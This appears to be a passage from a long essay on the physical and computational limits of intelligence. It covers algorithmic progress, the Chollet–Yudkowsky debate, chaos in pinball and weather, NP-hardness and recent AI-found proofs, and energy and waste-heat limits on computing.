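Jafari and colleagues also propose measuring capability by how close a system's errors on a set of tests come to the lowest achievable level. Capability rises by one unit when the average ratio of errors to that minimum falls by a factor of about 2.7. A system whose errors are twice the minimum on every test has only ln 2, or 0.69 units, left to gain. Its capability can't grow without limit, however much power it has, but the only reason is that the tests have a perfect score.

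### How fast algorithms improve

If the best program is unknown, the next most useful evidence is how quickly people find better ones. Researchers measure this by how fast the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. Genewein and colleagues estimate a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a result that took 81 units of computation would take one unit four years later.

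In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues studied where gains in training efficiency come from. According to an earlier estimate, training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times more efficient each year. Gundlach's team removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much worse the models became. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

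Most of the missing gain came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, from modest in small models to enormous in large ones. When this growth is included, the explained gain reaches 6,930 times at the largest scale.

Progress in algorithms therefore depends partly on progress in hardware. If a physical limit stopped computing power from growing, the advantage of methods that improve with scale would stop growing too. Forecasts that multiply a hardware gain by a separate software gain can thus be too high or too low when either gain slows down.

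The measurements also give a minimum for how far past programs were from the best possible one. If a result now takes one eighty-first of the computation it took four years ago, the old program used at least 81 times as much computation as necessary. The measurements don't give a maximum, and they provide little information about how much today's programs could still improve. Engineers working on error-correcting codes could measure how far their codes were from the best possible one because Shannon had calculated what it could achieve, but no comparable theorem exists for learning about the world.

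Chollet thinks the distance to the limit may be short. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly round. Such a ratio probably does have a maximum, but the comparison assumes that the ball is already nearly round. Gains of several thousandfold in the efficient use of computation over eleven years show that the programs of 2012 were far from the maximum. However, a system could come close to the best use of its computation and still need far more examples than a person does.

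### Diminishing returns

Some people accept that intelligence could keep rising but expect each step to cost so much more than the last that progress effectively stops. The best evidence for this is how language models improve with training. Their average error in predicting text roughly follows

error = minimum + a × C^(−α)

where C is the computation used in training, and a and α are constants. As Takahashi and Hayashi point out, the improvement from each additional joule then falls in proportion to C^(−(α + 1)). They attribute today's diminishing returns to algorithms and engineering losses, since current hardware is so far from thermodynamic limits.

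The formula can be used to convert a limit on computation roughly into a limit on performance. If α is 0.1, halving the avoidable error takes about a thousand times (2^10) as much computation. Ho and colleagues' limit for conventional chips would allow about 310 times as many four-bit operations per joule as Rubin performs. Reaching that limit, with the same energy and algorithms, would reduce the avoidable error by only 44%.

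Error in predicting text is a poor guide to what a system can do, so a 44% reduction could matter more than it sounds. If a task has 1,000 steps and fails when any step goes wrong, a system that makes a mistake on one step in 100 will almost never finish it. At one mistake in 1,000 steps, it succeeds 37% of the time, and at one in 10,000, it succeeds 90% of the time. The highest and lowest of these error rates differ by less than one percentage point.

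Diminishing returns on one measure can coincide with increasing returns on another. Diminishing returns are a good reason to expect rising costs, but whether those costs become prohibitive depends on what the extra ability is worth and how quickly computing gets cheaper.

### Environment and culture

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet argued that a mind's surroundings limit it more than its brain does. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the same year.

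Chollet began with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence doesn't exist, only intelligence specialised for particular problems. Yudkowsky replied that the average includes a vast number of worlds without regularities. If every sequence of coin flips is equally likely, a thousand heads in a row are no evidence about the next flip. But anyone who saw this with a real coin would suspect it was biased, and would usually be right. A method can be very general in a world with regularities, and people are general enough to have worked on the Moon, where none of their ancestors had lived.

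Yudkowsky is clearly right about the theorem. Chollet's other arguments rely on the observations that children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities, and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain proportionally exceptional power. He thought an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a clever person, because most human ability lies in books, tools and institutions. He expected civilisation as a whole to produce better AI at a roughly steady pace, because bottlenecks would cancel out any tendency to accelerate.

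Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between people reveal little about what other designs could do. The cleverest chimpanzee doesn't build rockets, but it would be wrong to infer that no primate can. His best example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the game in three days. He also cited world chess champion Garry Kasparov's win against thousands of people who had coordinated their moves online as evidence that a large group isn't always more capable than one very good mind.

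AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can do without human culture in at least one field. But Go is unusually well suited to this, because its rules fit in a few lines of code and the program could produce all the experience it needed by computing. Mathematics is similar, because a machine can check a proof without waiting for anything in the outside world. AI systems have since proved mathematical results that had defeated human experts. In a drug trial, by contrast, even researchers who think very fast have to wait months for patients to respond.

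The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the work faster thinking can't speed up. Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for their computers. By Amdahl's law, that would mean about 2% of the work doesn't speed up at all. If that share were 20%, progress could be at most five times faster. Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky measured the share, and it surely varies from field to field.

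Chollet's bottlenecks are real, but they aren't limits on computation. Faster chips don't shorten a drug trial, so trials could hold a machine back while its hardware was still many orders of magnitude from the physical limits. Cleverer researchers might also need fewer trials. Yudkowsky accepted that growth must eventually stop for lack of matter and usable energy, but he objected to treating the existence of a limit as reassuring, since the limit could be too high to keep anyone safe. He gave the example of a supernova, which has a finite temperature but would still kill anyone in a fireproof suit.

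### Universal explainers

By contrast, the physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can create and understand any explanation that any mind could. He considers people universal in much the same way as general-purpose computers, each of which can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. If he is right, a superhuman AI could be faster than a person and remember more, but none of its ideas would be permanently beyond human understanding. On this view, Walsh's dog will never play good chess because dogs lack this universality, and nothing could surpass people in the way that people surpass dogs.

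Nobody has proved that people are universal explainers. The theorem about computers shows that a person with enough paper could carry out the steps of any program, but carrying out steps doesn't guarantee understanding them. Someone could do a language model's arithmetic by hand without learning why the model produced one word rather than another.

Even if Deutsch is right about what a person could do with enough time and memory, time and memory are most of what matters in practice. A person who did one arithmetic operation every ten seconds, without sleeping, would take 19,000 years to compute a single token from a model the size of Gemma 4. A machine that does in an hour what would take a person longer than recorded history has an advantage that amounts to more than speed.

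Deutsch's view also ties intelligence more closely to physics than the other views do. If minds above the human threshold differ only in speed, memory and what they have learned, then the physical limits on speed and memory limit how far any mind can surpass a person. Machines are still many orders of magnitude away from those physical limits.

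## Chaos and computational hardness as limits on any reasoner

Faster and larger machines help more with some tasks than others. Some forecasts fail because nobody can measure the present precisely enough, and more computing power doesn't fix that. Other problems come with all the information needed to solve them, but solving them may take more steps than any machine could perform.

### Errors that keep doubling

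In a chaotic system, small errors grow by roughly the same factor in each interval of time. Suppose a forecaster knows a storm's position to within a kilometre, the error doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 1,000 kilometres. Ten doublings multiply the error by 2^10, or 1,024, so the forecast lasts ten days. Knowing the position to within a metre would be a thousandfold improvement, but it would add only ten more days. In general,

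forecast length = doubling time × log2(largest tolerable error/starting error)

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, worked through a simple case for the research group AI Impacts. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, which have a radius R of 2 centimetres and are at least L = 5 centimetres apart. Imagine two possible paths towards a disk, parallel and a tiny distance d apart. They meet the curved surface at angles that differ by at least d/R, and the reflection doubles that difference. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the two paths are at least

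L × 2d/R = 5d

apart. The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at the size of an atom, 10^-10 metres, it reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, and nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next disk at all. Predicting even eight bounces requires knowing the starting position to within about 50 nanometres.

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because he assumes quantum mechanics rules out placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. That assumption is wrong for something as heavy as a pinball. The uncertainty principle limits how precisely position and momentum can both be fixed, but the position of an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second could be uncertain by only about 10^-17 metres when it reached the first disk, ten million times less than the width of an atom. Because the error grows about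 fivefold with each bounce, and 5^10 is about ten million, this extra precision adds only ten bounces. The limit is therefore about 22 bounces, which is still small, as Heninger concluded.

In a passage reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2025), Heninger and Johnson conclude that even a superintelligence would not be omniscient, because some important facts about the future are impossible for any mind to predict. AI Impacts adds that other facts about a chaotic system, such as its statistics, may still be predictable. For example, London's average July rainfall is easy to estimate, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next July.

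### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-known test of how far ahead anyone can predict. The usual estimate of the limit, about two weeks, goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. But a constant doubling time doesn't set a final limit, because each improvement in measurement adds a few days to the forecast.

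In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there is a final limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, because errors grow faster in small features of the weather than in large ones. An error about a gust of wind soon spoils the forecast for the surrounding cloud, and later for the whole storm.

Some round numbers show how this leads to a limit. Suppose an error takes five days to spread to the largest weather systems from features half their size. In turbulence, halving the size of a feature cuts this time to about 63%, so the step before takes 3.1 days, the one before that 2.0 days, and so on. The total for all the steps, however many there are, is

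5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

Observing ever smaller features adds more steps at the beginning, but they are so short that the total never exceeds 13.5 days.

Lorenz later acknowledged that his model left out some important processes, including the way storms draw energy from the temperature difference between the tropics and the poles. More realistic models have given somewhat longer limits, of about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

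Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere and compared it with the weather that followed. They then traced the errors back through the model to find a slightly different starting state that would have given a better forecast, and repeated this many times.

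They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The error in ten-day forecasts fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of those starting times, they also adjusted the starting state to fit the following 32 days. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and showed some skill until day 33. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

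Nobody can make real forecasts this way, because finding the right starting state requires knowing the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting states exist. If those states were closer to the truth than the recorded ones, anyone who could measure the atmosphere well enough could predict it for about a month.

However, the adjustments may have worked mainly by compensating for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Chaos also makes this kind of fitting easier, because small differences double about once a day in GraphCast, so a tiny change at the start can change the forecast a lot two weeks later.

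A follow-up experiment strengthens this doubt. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted the model instead of the starting weather, separately for each of 36 dates. A correction with 1,536 adjustable numbers cut the ten-day error by 71%, and one with about 90,000 cut it by 86%, as much as adjusting the starting weather had. The improvement from adjusting the starting weather therefore doesn't show that errors in it caused the forecast error. Vonich and Hakim now say that overfitting, or tailoring a model too closely to one known outcome, makes it uncertain whether their 30-day result supports a longer natural limit.

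Two weeks is still a reasonable estimate of the limit for day-by-day forecasts, although nobody has proved it. The original experiment weakens the case for it somewhat, because the usual theory implies that no starting state should give a skilful forecast for a month.

### Problems that are hard to solve

A reasoner may also have all the information it needs but be unable to work through it in time. One example is the problem of colouring a network of linked points with three colours so that no two linked points match. A valid colouring can be very hard to find, even though a proposed one is easy to check. A network of 250 points has about 10^119 possible colourings, close to Lloyd and Reilly's limit of 10^120 operations for the whole universe since the Big Bang.

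Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can check a proof that the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Three-colouring is NP-hard, as are many problems in scheduling, packing and route planning.

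Nearly all experts believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. It was still unproved in late November 2026, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof was "not far" (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*).

If P ≠ NP, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, but some cases are still easy. For example, three-colouring a network is trivial if every point has at most two links, because at least one colour is always free for the next point. NP-hardness also concerns exact solutions, and a delivery company can use a route slightly longer than the shortest.

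### How hard approximate answers are

Approximate answers can be hard to find too. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If some solution satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by guessing one value and following the rules from there. Khot conjectured that a small amount of conflict between the rules makes the puzzle very hard. He proposed that, given enough possible values for each variable, it is NP-hard even to distinguish a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can be satisfied together from one in which at most 1% can.

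OpenAI published an AI-generated proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a version that a computer can check. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that, for many optimisation problems, the proof implies it is NP-hard to guarantee an answer even slightly better than a standard technique gives. The technique replaces yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities, solves that easier problem and rounds the result.

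One such problem is to divide a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Assigning the points at random puts half the links between the groups on average. The standard technique guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum, and guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard if the unique games conjecture is true.

Three-colouring is also hard to approximate. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026), Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students published a proof in September 2026 that colouring a three-colourable network stays NP-hard with any fixed number of extra colours. Unless P = NP, no fast method can always colour such a network, even with a hundred colours.

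These results rule out getting around NP-hardness by accepting a slightly worse answer. But they concern only the worst case, and a method with a poor guarantee may do very well on the networks people actually have.

### Lower bounds that people only believed

A lower bound is a minimum number of steps that any method must take. Some lower bounds have proofs, but others are conjectures that rest mainly on experts' failure to find a faster method. Several of these conjectures turned out to be false in late 2026.

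The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, is an example. Computing it directly from n measurements takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, takes about n log n. For a million measurements, that reduces a trillion operations to about 20 million. Mathematicians have proved that n log n is the minimum only under extra restrictions. A 1973 proof, for instance, assumed that the method never multiplies by a number larger than one.

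In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for computing the Fourier transform that takes very slightly fewer than n log n operations. In November it proved that the minimum is about n√(log n) (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). The proof shows that some method comes very close to this minimum and that no method can do much better. It covers all linear circuits, in which each step multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results.

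For a million measurements, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the largest possible saving is a factor of four or five. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the count leaves out data movement. The new minimum is a theorem about linear circuits, so a different kind of method might avoid it, just as engineers in other fields have avoided limits tied to particular designs.

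Multiplying whole numbers has a similar history. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, notes that experts widely believed n log n was the best possible running time for n-digit numbers, until OpenAI's model found a slightly faster algorithm.

Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved a more important belief, the exponential time hypothesis (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). It states that some NP-hard problems with n yes-or-no variables need at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Researchers had used it to derive many other lower bounds. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler disproof that followed a month later.

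This has no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method still tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions that a solution must meet). No computer could store such a problem. The method also doesn't refute P ≠ NP, because its running time grows faster than any fixed power of n.

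Experts can also expect too much of future algorithms. Many thought that multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) might take little more than n² steps, about as many as it takes to write down the answer. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), OpenAI claims to have proved in November that the number of steps must grow as n^(9/4). If so, multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows would take a billion steps instead of 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

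A lower bound that is believed but unproven is therefore weak evidence about what a much better reasoner could do. Often its only support is that people have looked for a faster method and not found one, and in these cases AI found one. P ≠ NP has stronger support, since a fast method for any one of thousands of well-studied problems would refute it. However, the new methods for Fourier transforms and whole numbers save little computation, and the one for NP-hard problems saves none on any input that a computer could hold.

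### Avoiding the hard problem

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even an AI a thousand times smarter than people couldn't predict a complex world, and that this and other constraints probably cap AI at the level of a very intelligent, very knowledgeable person. As evidence, it claims that nobody can predict the weather more than three days ahead, but forecasts of large weather patterns are useful for more than a week.

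*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments of this kind would apply equally well to people. People can't predict chaotic systems far ahead either, yet they carry out complicated plans and are far more capable than other animals. Chaos does narrow the gap between minds at predicting such systems, since a much better forecaster of pinball can predict only a few more bounces, but that doesn't mean the gap is small at other tasks.

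Heninger himself points out that professional pinball players don't try to predict the chaotic part of the game. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and repeat. In a comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a reader replies that control usually works this way. In a comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a reader argues that intelligence is less about predicting events than about steering them.

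Steering can take far less precision than predicting. Suppose a machine could measure the ball after every bounce and nudge it back to within a micrometre of its intended path. The error would grow to about five micrometres by the next bounce, when the machine would correct it again. The machine could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely, although nobody could predict 30 bounces of an uncorrected ball.

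This works only if the agent can observe the system and act on it before the errors grow too large. Nobody can do that with the atmosphere, because the measurements are too sparse and the available pushes too crude. Vonich and Hakim could steer GraphCast's forecasts because they had complete access to the model and knew the result they wanted. People who can't predict or control storms can still prepare for them by building sea walls and keeping ships in port.

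An agent facing an NP-hard problem often has similar options. An airline that can't find the best timetable can leave more time between flights, which makes a workable one easier to find.

Switching to an easier problem is more difficult when an opponent sets the problem. A cipher's designers choose a calculation that is hard for an attacker, although the attacker may be able to steal the key instead. NP-hardness wouldn't make a cipher safe, because an NP-hard problem may be hard only in some cases, while a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key. The security of widely used ciphers depends on lower bounds that are believed but not proved, and Aaronson expects some of the algorithms that AI is now finding to break ciphers in current use.

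## How much computation the available energy could support

How much computing people could ever do depends on how much energy their machines can get and how much computing those machines do per joule. In a "rough research note" published in March 2025, Forethought combined these two factors with the possible gains from better software to estimate how far AI could still grow. It said it was less confident in the note's methods and conclusions.

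| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | 12 (range 9 to 15) |
| Better chips | 2 with present designs, 6 near the Landauer limit |
| Energy captured on Earth | 5 |
| Energy from the rest of the Sun's output | 9 more |

The estimate covers only physical limits. Forethought accepts that regulation or diminishing returns could slow progress long before AI reaches them.

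### Chips and energy

The chip estimate starts from the Landauer limit of about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. A FLOP on eight-bit numbers erases at least eight bits, and Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds the total to ten:

3 × 10^20 / 10 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule

Chips of early 2025 did about 10^13, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. The lower figure of two orders of magnitude comes from the 200-fold limit on improvement in conventional chips.

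The starting figure is still about right, since Rubin does 7.6 × 10^12 eight-bit FLOP per joule. The assumption of ten erasures per operation is more doubtful, because an ordinary eight-bit multiplier discards about 512 bits. That would lower the limit to 6 × 10^17 FLOP per joule and leave room for just under five orders of magnitude of improvement. Reaching six would require a circuit that clears its intermediate results reversibly, and a designer who could build one might be able to exceed six.

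Forethought estimated that data centres use 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and that AI accounts for 10 to 20% of that. AI's share of electricity could therefore grow about a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would increase the energy available to AI about 300,000-fold, or five and a half orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's whole output would multiply that by another billion.

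These figures look slightly low. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) puts the average electricity use of data centres in 2025 at 55 gigawatts. Applying Forethought's shares to that figure gives 5 to 11 gigawatts for AI. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, nearly 17 orders of magnitude more, but the estimate allows only 14. The difference comes from rounding down, leaving energy for other uses, and applying the growth in all energy to a share of electricity.

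### Software and the guess about GPT-6

The software estimate compares AI training with human learning. Forethought puts a person's lifetime learning at 10^24 FLOP, based on a brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second for about 30 years. It guessed that OpenAI's GPT-6, which didn't yet exist, would need 10^29 FLOP to train, assuming that training computation would grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's computations were as useful as one of a person's, the model would be 100,000 times less efficient at learning.

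Machines could learn more efficiently than people do. People spend little of their lives on focused study and could learn from much better material, and evolution found the brain's methods by blind search. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for these possible gains, citing an estimate by Davidson and Houlden.

GPT-6 Astra has since come out, and Forethought's guess that it would take 10^29 FLOP looks too high. A site as large as New Carlisle, filled with NVIDIA's B300 chips working on eight-bit numbers, could do 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Large training runs often use only a fifth of their chips' capacity, so three months would yield about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and 10^29 would take nearly five years. Unless OpenAI combined many sites of that size, GPT-6 probably took at most a tenth of the computation Forethought guessed. That would reduce the first part of the software estimate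 from five orders of magnitude to four or fewer.

The comparison with the brain could be off by more. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, which puts a lifetime's learning at 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. That shifts the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude either way. The other 4 to 10 orders are a judgement about how much better teaching and a better brain could do, and nobody has tested either at that scale. Most of the uncertainty in the whole estimate is therefore about software. The software range is six orders by Forethought's own account and about ten once the uncertainty about the brain is included, while astronomers know the Sun's output to within a few per cent.

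### How much heat the Earth can lose

Nearly all the energy a computer uses on Earth ends up as heat there. The planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises as the fourth power of its temperature. Adding 1% to the heat it must lose therefore raises its temperature by about a quarter of 1%. The Earth absorbs 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and has an average surface temperature of 288 kelvins, so an added power P causes

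warming ≈ (288/4) × P/(1.2 × 10^17 W)

People now use energy at a rate of 1.9 × 10^13 watts, and the heat this releases warms the Earth by about 0.01 °C. If AI's power use grew 300,000-fold from 8 gigawatts, it would reach 2.4 × 10^15 watts and add 1.4 °C. Feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, would probably double or triple that warming.

Waste heat contributes little to global warming today, at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. But *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) finds that an Earth-like planet could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use kept growing by 1% a year.

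AI's energy use is growing much faster than that. The power that AI chips need has recently grown by about 80% a year, and at that rate a demand of 8 gigawatts would reach 2.4 × 10^15 watts in just over 20 years. That is more than a hundred times all the energy people use now, so the cost of building power stations would probably slow the growth before then.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C. They assume growth of 15% a year, the recent rate for data centres as a whole. Their formula gives about 60 years if the world's total energy use grows at that rate, and over 400 years at the 2.1% average since 1964. The 60-year figure is too short, because only computing is growing that fast. Applying 15% growth to data centres' energy use alone gives about a century. Lasting damage to the climate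 would come long before the oceans boiled.

Zhu and Zhu argue that heat will be AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), they estimate how much more heat the Earth can take. They calculate that warming it by a further 0.3 °C, to 1.5 °C above its pre-industrial temperature, takes 1.42 × 10^23 joules. The planet now gains 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year, so at the current rate it would reach that temperature in 6.5 years.

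Hardly any of that heat comes from computers. It comes mostly from sunlight and is kept from escaping by greenhouse gases. All data centres together used 1.75 × 10^18 joules of electricity in 2025, about 12,500 times less. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that AI's waste heat is a minor factor so far, but suggest that unrestrained AI growth could shorten the 6.5 years to four or five. Computer heat alone could do that only if it averaged about 3 × 10^14 watts over those years, about 16 times the world's present energy use. The countdown is a warning about greenhouse gases and provides little evidence about a limit on computing.

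The amount of heat added also depends on the energy source. Zhu and Zhu call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe because they only redirect heat that was already arriving. This is nearly right for wind, but a solar panel can also absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the light and turns 25% into electricity, on ground that reflects 30%. The Earth then absorbs an extra 0.8 joules for each joule of electricity. A nuclear plant that is 33% efficient adds three joules. Panels over dark ocean might add nothing. Solar power can therefore raise the limit several times over but can't remove it, because the Earth receives a finite amount of sunlight. Forethought's 3,000-fold increase in energy supply would need about half as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

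Economists have begun to include this limit in their models. *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025) presents a model in which growth continues in the long run only if people do something about waste heat.

### Moving computers into space

A computer in orbit can run on sunlight that would have missed the Earth, and it can radiate its heat away from the planet. Zhu and Zhu point out that all the heat has to leave as radiation, because a vacuum is a good insulator. They say that cooling gigawatts of computing would take fins covering several square kilometres. In their second paper, they conclude that orbital computing can't grow enough to relieve the Earth much.

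Cooling doesn't seem to justify that conclusion. A surface at 300 kelvins radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a flat radiator needs an area of 1.1 square kilometres to shed a gigawatt, if neither side faces the Sun or the Earth. Solar panels with 25% efficiency would need to cover 2.9 square kilometres to supply that gigawatt, more than twice the area of the radiator.

Rockets also release heat, and Zhu and Zhu argue that an orbital data centre must run long enough to make up for the heat of its launch. If a rocket burns fuel worth 5 × 10^8 joules for each kilogram it puts in orbit, and each kilogram of the data centre uses 20 watts, the data centre would have to run for about ten months to release as much heat as its launch did.

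The amount of material is a bigger obstacle. Supplying 2.4 × 10^15 watts would take about seven million square kilometres of solar panels, nearly the area of Australia. At one kilogram per square metre, the panels would weigh seven billion tonnes without the chips. Going much beyond the Earth's heat limit would probably require factories that used material from the Moon or asteroids. If people could build such factories, the next limit would be the Sun's output.

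### Computing with a whole star

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by their power use. In the version common today, Type I uses about as much power as reaches a planet from its star, Type II uses the star's whole output, and Type III uses a galaxy's. Gurses adds a measure of how efficiently a civilisation uses that power. The scale is the sum of two numbers:

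K = (log10 P − 6)/10

B = (1/10) × log10(2.61 × 10^-23 J/ε)

P is the civilisation's power in watts, and ε is the energy the civilisation uses to set one bit. The value 2.61 × 10^-23 joules is the Landauer limit for a machine that rejects heat at 2.7 kelvins, the present temperature of the sky. Each unit on the scale represents ten orders of magnitude in operations per second.

Humanity has a K of 0.73. Switching a transistor takes about 1.5 × 10^-15 joules, counting losses in power stations, which gives a B of −0.78 and a total of −0.05. If all of humanity's energy went into switching transistors, they could switch 1.3 × 10^28 times a second. A civilisation with 10^26 watts that erased bits at the Landauer limit for 300 kelvins would score 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. Each 0.1 is one order of magnitude, so that is 18.5 orders above humanity's total. AI chips use roughly a thousandth of humanity's energy,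 so measuring from AI's current use instead adds three orders, for a total of 21 or 22. Forethought's chip and energy terms add up to 20 orders.

At 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, the Sun's output would power 10^46 FLOP per second, enough for 10^31 minds if each needs 10^15 FLOP per second. At the efficiency of today's chips, about 10^13 FLOP per joule, the same output would support about 4 × 10^24 minds. These figures are capacities, calculated as if every operation were equally valuable.

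Colder machines could do more computation with the same sunlight but would need far larger radiators. Gurses calculates that a machine radiating 10^26 watts at 300 kelvins would need a sphere slightly smaller than the Earth's orbit. At 3 kelvins the machine could erase a hundred times as many bits per joule, but the sphere's radius would be about 15,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and light would take three months to travel from its centre to its surface.

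### Waiting for a colder universe

The sky is also getting colder as the universe expands, which lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argued that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should therefore gather its resources, shut down and wait. They offered this as a reason why nobody has seen any aliens. They also argued that reversible computing doesn't remove the incentive to wait, because even a reversible machine has to erase its errors.

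Waiting for the universe to cool eventually stops helping, because its expansion is accelerating. This acceleration creates a horizon, a distance beyond which no signal can ever reach us, and the horizon gives off faint radiation at about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvins. The sky will cool to that temperature in about 1.4 trillion years and then stay there. A joule could then erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can with today's sky. Converting the Earth's mass into energy then would power more erasures than converting the mass of the observable universe now.

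The gain in practice would be much smaller, because a working machine warms itself. Sandberg and colleagues consider a machine as large as a supercluster of galaxies, with a radius of about 160 million light years. Using one watt would keep it at 2.8 × 10^-11 kelvins, far above the final temperature of the sky. Their more realistic design runs at 10^-8 kelvins on 10^10 watts and makes 10^93 erasures over 5.7 × 10^44 years. Because the energy per erasure is proportional to temperature, the same energy could power only about one 300-millionth as many erasures at 2.7 kelvins. The sky will cool to 10^-8 kelvins in about 270 billion years.

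Charles Bennett, who showed how to compute reversibly, rejected the argument with Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They pointed out that a machine can put its entropy into matter now instead of into the sky, because the universe is full of matter that is hotter or colder than its surroundings.

Take two bodies at 400 and 100 kelvins, each of which needs 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin. An ideal heat engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits, with all the energy and entropy ending up in the bodies. They finish at the same temperature, 250 kelvins, and their entropy has risen by

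1,000 × ln(250²/(400 × 100)) ≈ 446 joules per kelvin

Dividing by k ln 2 gives 4.7 × 10^25 erasures. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the calculation, so waiting for the sky to cool wouldn't increase this number.

Waiting helps only after a civilisation has brought all the matter it can reach to one temperature. If that matter is warmer than the sky, the number of further erasures is proportional to

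T/Tsky − 1 − ln(T/Tsky)

where T is the temperature of the matter. For matter at 300 kelvins, this comes to about 105 with a sky at 2.7 kelvins and about 1,100 with one at 0.27. Using the difference now would give up most of the later gain. Even then, a civilisation could enclose some of the present background radiation in a box and use it as another place to put entropy.

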